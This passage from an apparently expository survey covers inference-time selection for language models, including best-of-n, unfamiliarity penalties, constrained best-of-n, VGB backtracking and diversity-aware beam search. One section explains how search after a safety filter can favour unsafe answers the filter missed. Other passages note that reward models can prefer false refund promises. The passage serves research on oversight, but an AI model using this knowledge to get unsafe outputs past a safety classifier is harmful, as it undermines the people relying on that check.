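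| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

The second network was trained only on questions from GSM8K. On harder mathematics and the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model, so the reward model was making selection worse. With the penalty alone, accuracy still fell slightly with more draws, and the method has no general guarantee against a larger drop. Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over best-of-n only in a simplified setting with linear rewards and strong assumptions.

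The results depend on the design of the second network. When it predicted the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 draws was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method. A larger network that predicted the features more accurately did worse than a small one. Yu and colleagues think this is because it also predicted the features of unusual answers too well. The method adds about as much computation as scoring each answer a second time.

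Unfamiliarity is only an indirect sign of error. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the usual format for the final result. The penalty could also lower the rank of a correct answer in an unusual format or an original proof. But it would barely lower the rank of a false refund promise that appears in 20% of the shop's drafts, because such promises are familiar.

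### Safety filters that search can exploit

Another precaution is constrained best-of-n, which discards unsafe answers before choosing the best of the rest. A safety model scores each of the n sampled answers, and the program drops those below a threshold. It then returns the remaining answer with the highest reward-model score, or nothing if no answer passes.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (August 2026) showed in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* how this can fail. The filter lets through some unsafe answers, and the reward model may score them highly. If such answers make up a share p of base outputs and outscore every safe answer, the program returns one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n after n draws, which is 63% for p = 0.01 and n = 100. They also prove that the probability can approach 1 when the top safe and unsafe answers have overlapping scores, as long as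 unsafe answers become sufficiently more common among the highest scores. This can happen even when the filter and the reward model both have low average error rates.

The test of the pipeline used 714 harmful requests, with 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered the responses, and a separate classifier judged whether the selected ones were unsafe. With one reward model, the unsafe share of selected responses rose from 9.1% at one draw to 13.4% at 256. In nearly all of the unsafe cases at 256 draws, a safe response was also available but scored lower.

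With a different reward model, the unsafe share fell to 6.8% on the same responses with the same filter. Whether more search after filtering reduces safety therefore depends on how the reward model ranks the unsafe responses that the filter missed. The study's judge is a model that can make mistakes, so the comparison between reward models is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Wachi and colleagues also applied a chi-squared penalty after the filter. The guarantee does not depend on n, but it is weak. If 1% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 9 can still return an unsafe one 31% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same divergence but returns an unsafe answer at most 10% of the time, because it also caps the density ratio. In their experiment, the penalty limited the increase in unsafe responses with the first reward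 model. With the second, 8.7% of responses were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-n, because the penalty weakened the effect of a ranking that was reducing unsafe responses.

### Backtracking when step scores are wrong

In step-by-step search, small errors in the process reward model can accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with texts made of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where the goal is to sample evenly from texts without a *c*. Suppose the score of a partial text is 10% too high whenever it ends in *a*. A program that weights each next letter by its score then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.19 for texts of 100 letters and 0.55 for texts of 1,000.

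The VGB method lets the program delete its last step. At each partial answer, the weight for adding a step is that step's base probability times the score of the extended answer. The weight for deleting the last step is the score of the current answer. Half of the time the program stays where it is, which the proof requires. Otherwise, it picks among these moves in proportion to their weights.

Because the program can delete steps as well as add them, errors in earlier scores don't affect the share of time it spends at a finished answer in the long run. The program adds a given step to a partial answer as often as it deletes that step, at a rate proportional to the extended answer's base probability times its score. A finished answer connects only to the partial answer one step shorter, so the share of time the program spends there depends on the finished answer's own base probability and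 final score.

This requires an exact final score, such as a unit test result. If every earlier score is also within a constant factor of the correct value, a run needs on the order of H² moves for an answer of H steps. A run may stop at an unfinished answer, so the program may need about H runs, or H³ moves in total. For 100 steps, that is on the order of a million moves, compared with 100 for writing the answer once. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a variant would need only about H² moves. They also give a weaker guarantee for when the earlier scores are accurate only on average and the final score is inexact. Under it, most good answers keep a reasonable probability, but the program may not sample them in the right proportions.

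In small experiments, VGB balanced accuracy and variety better than blockwise best-of-n at completing sequences of brackets. When writing tests for a Python function, it matched the correct distribution of test lengths better than sampling without backtracking. To save time, these runs stopped at the first finished answer, which can bias the results. Backtracking also doesn't correct errors in the final score, so if a reward model gives false refund promises the top final score, VGB will make them more common.

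### Keeping partial answers with different errors

A process reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. A developer could generate several completions of each of many partial answers, record how often the result is correct, and train the model to predict a range of success rates. A search that ranks partial answers by the bottom of the range would prefer one with a range of 0.65 to 0.75 over one with a range of 0.4 to 1. The uncertainty estimate must differ between candidates to affect the choice, because beam search keeps the same partial answers if calibration lowers all scores without changing their order. The ranges can also be wrong for unusual partial answers, which search is especially likely to find.

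In August 2026, Joo and Klabjan proposed a method that accounts for errors shared by similar partial answers. When the search keeps m candidates, it chooses the set with the highest value of

(sum of scores) − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs, counting each candidate with itself).

Similarity comes from the process reward model's internal representation and runs from near 0 for very different candidates to 1 for identical ones. Suppose two nearly identical candidates score 0.90 and 0.89, and a very different one scores 0.80. With B = 0.3, the similar pair has a value of 1.79 − 0.3 × √4 = 1.19. The search instead keeps the first and third candidates, whose value is higher at 1.70 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.28. If the model has overrated the style of the similar pair, the search can still continue from the third candidate.

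The penalty equals the largest possible total error, assuming that errors vary smoothly between similar candidates and that B correctly limits their size. The search therefore maximizes the worst-case total value of the set it keeps. Finding the best set exactly is hard, so the program uses a fast approximation that adds about 0.3% to the running time.

The method was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons. On GSM8K and MATH-500, its accuracy differed from that of ordinary search with the same process reward model by −0.2 to +4.4 percentage points. The paper's average relative gains of 17% to 35% are due in large part to two competition sets with 30 problems each, where a few extra correct answers make a large relative difference. When Joo and Klabjan added strong random noise to the scores on 100 problems, accuracy fell by 1.4% with their method and 12.7% with ordinary search.

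The weak point is again the estimate of error. Without true step scores, the program sets B from how much the process reward varies within a partial answer. If the reward model were consistently and confidently wrong, its scores would vary little and the penalty would be too small. Fixed values of B gave 71% to 78% accuracy on the 100 problems, compared with 79% for the estimated value and 76% for ordinary search, so a poorly chosen B can do worse than no penalty.

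### How the rules compare

| Rule | What the developer must supply | What it guarantees | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Fraction q | Any average harm at most 1/q times the base policy's | Caps rare good answers too |
| Soft best-of-n | Temperature and n | Approaches the tilted policy as n grows | Many draws at low temperatures |
| Best-of-Poisson with HedgeTune | Sample of true scores | Best setting, if there is one turning point and the sample is representative | Rare errors may be missing from the sample |
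| InferenceTimePessimism | Penalty weight β | Regret limit that does not grow with n | Best β depends on unknown errors |
| Caution | Ordinary answers, penalty weight | Advantage over best-of-n in a linear model | Penalizes unusual correct answers |
| Constrained best-of-n | Safety model and threshold | Every returned answer passes the filter | Search can favour the filter's mistakes |
| Backtracking (VGB) | Final score and step scores | Correct proportions if the final score is exact | On the order of H² moves or more |
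| Joo and Klabjan's method | Similarity measure and B | Best worst-case value, approximately, if errors are smooth | B may be too small |

Joo and Klabjan's method does not limit divergence any more than ordinary beam search does.
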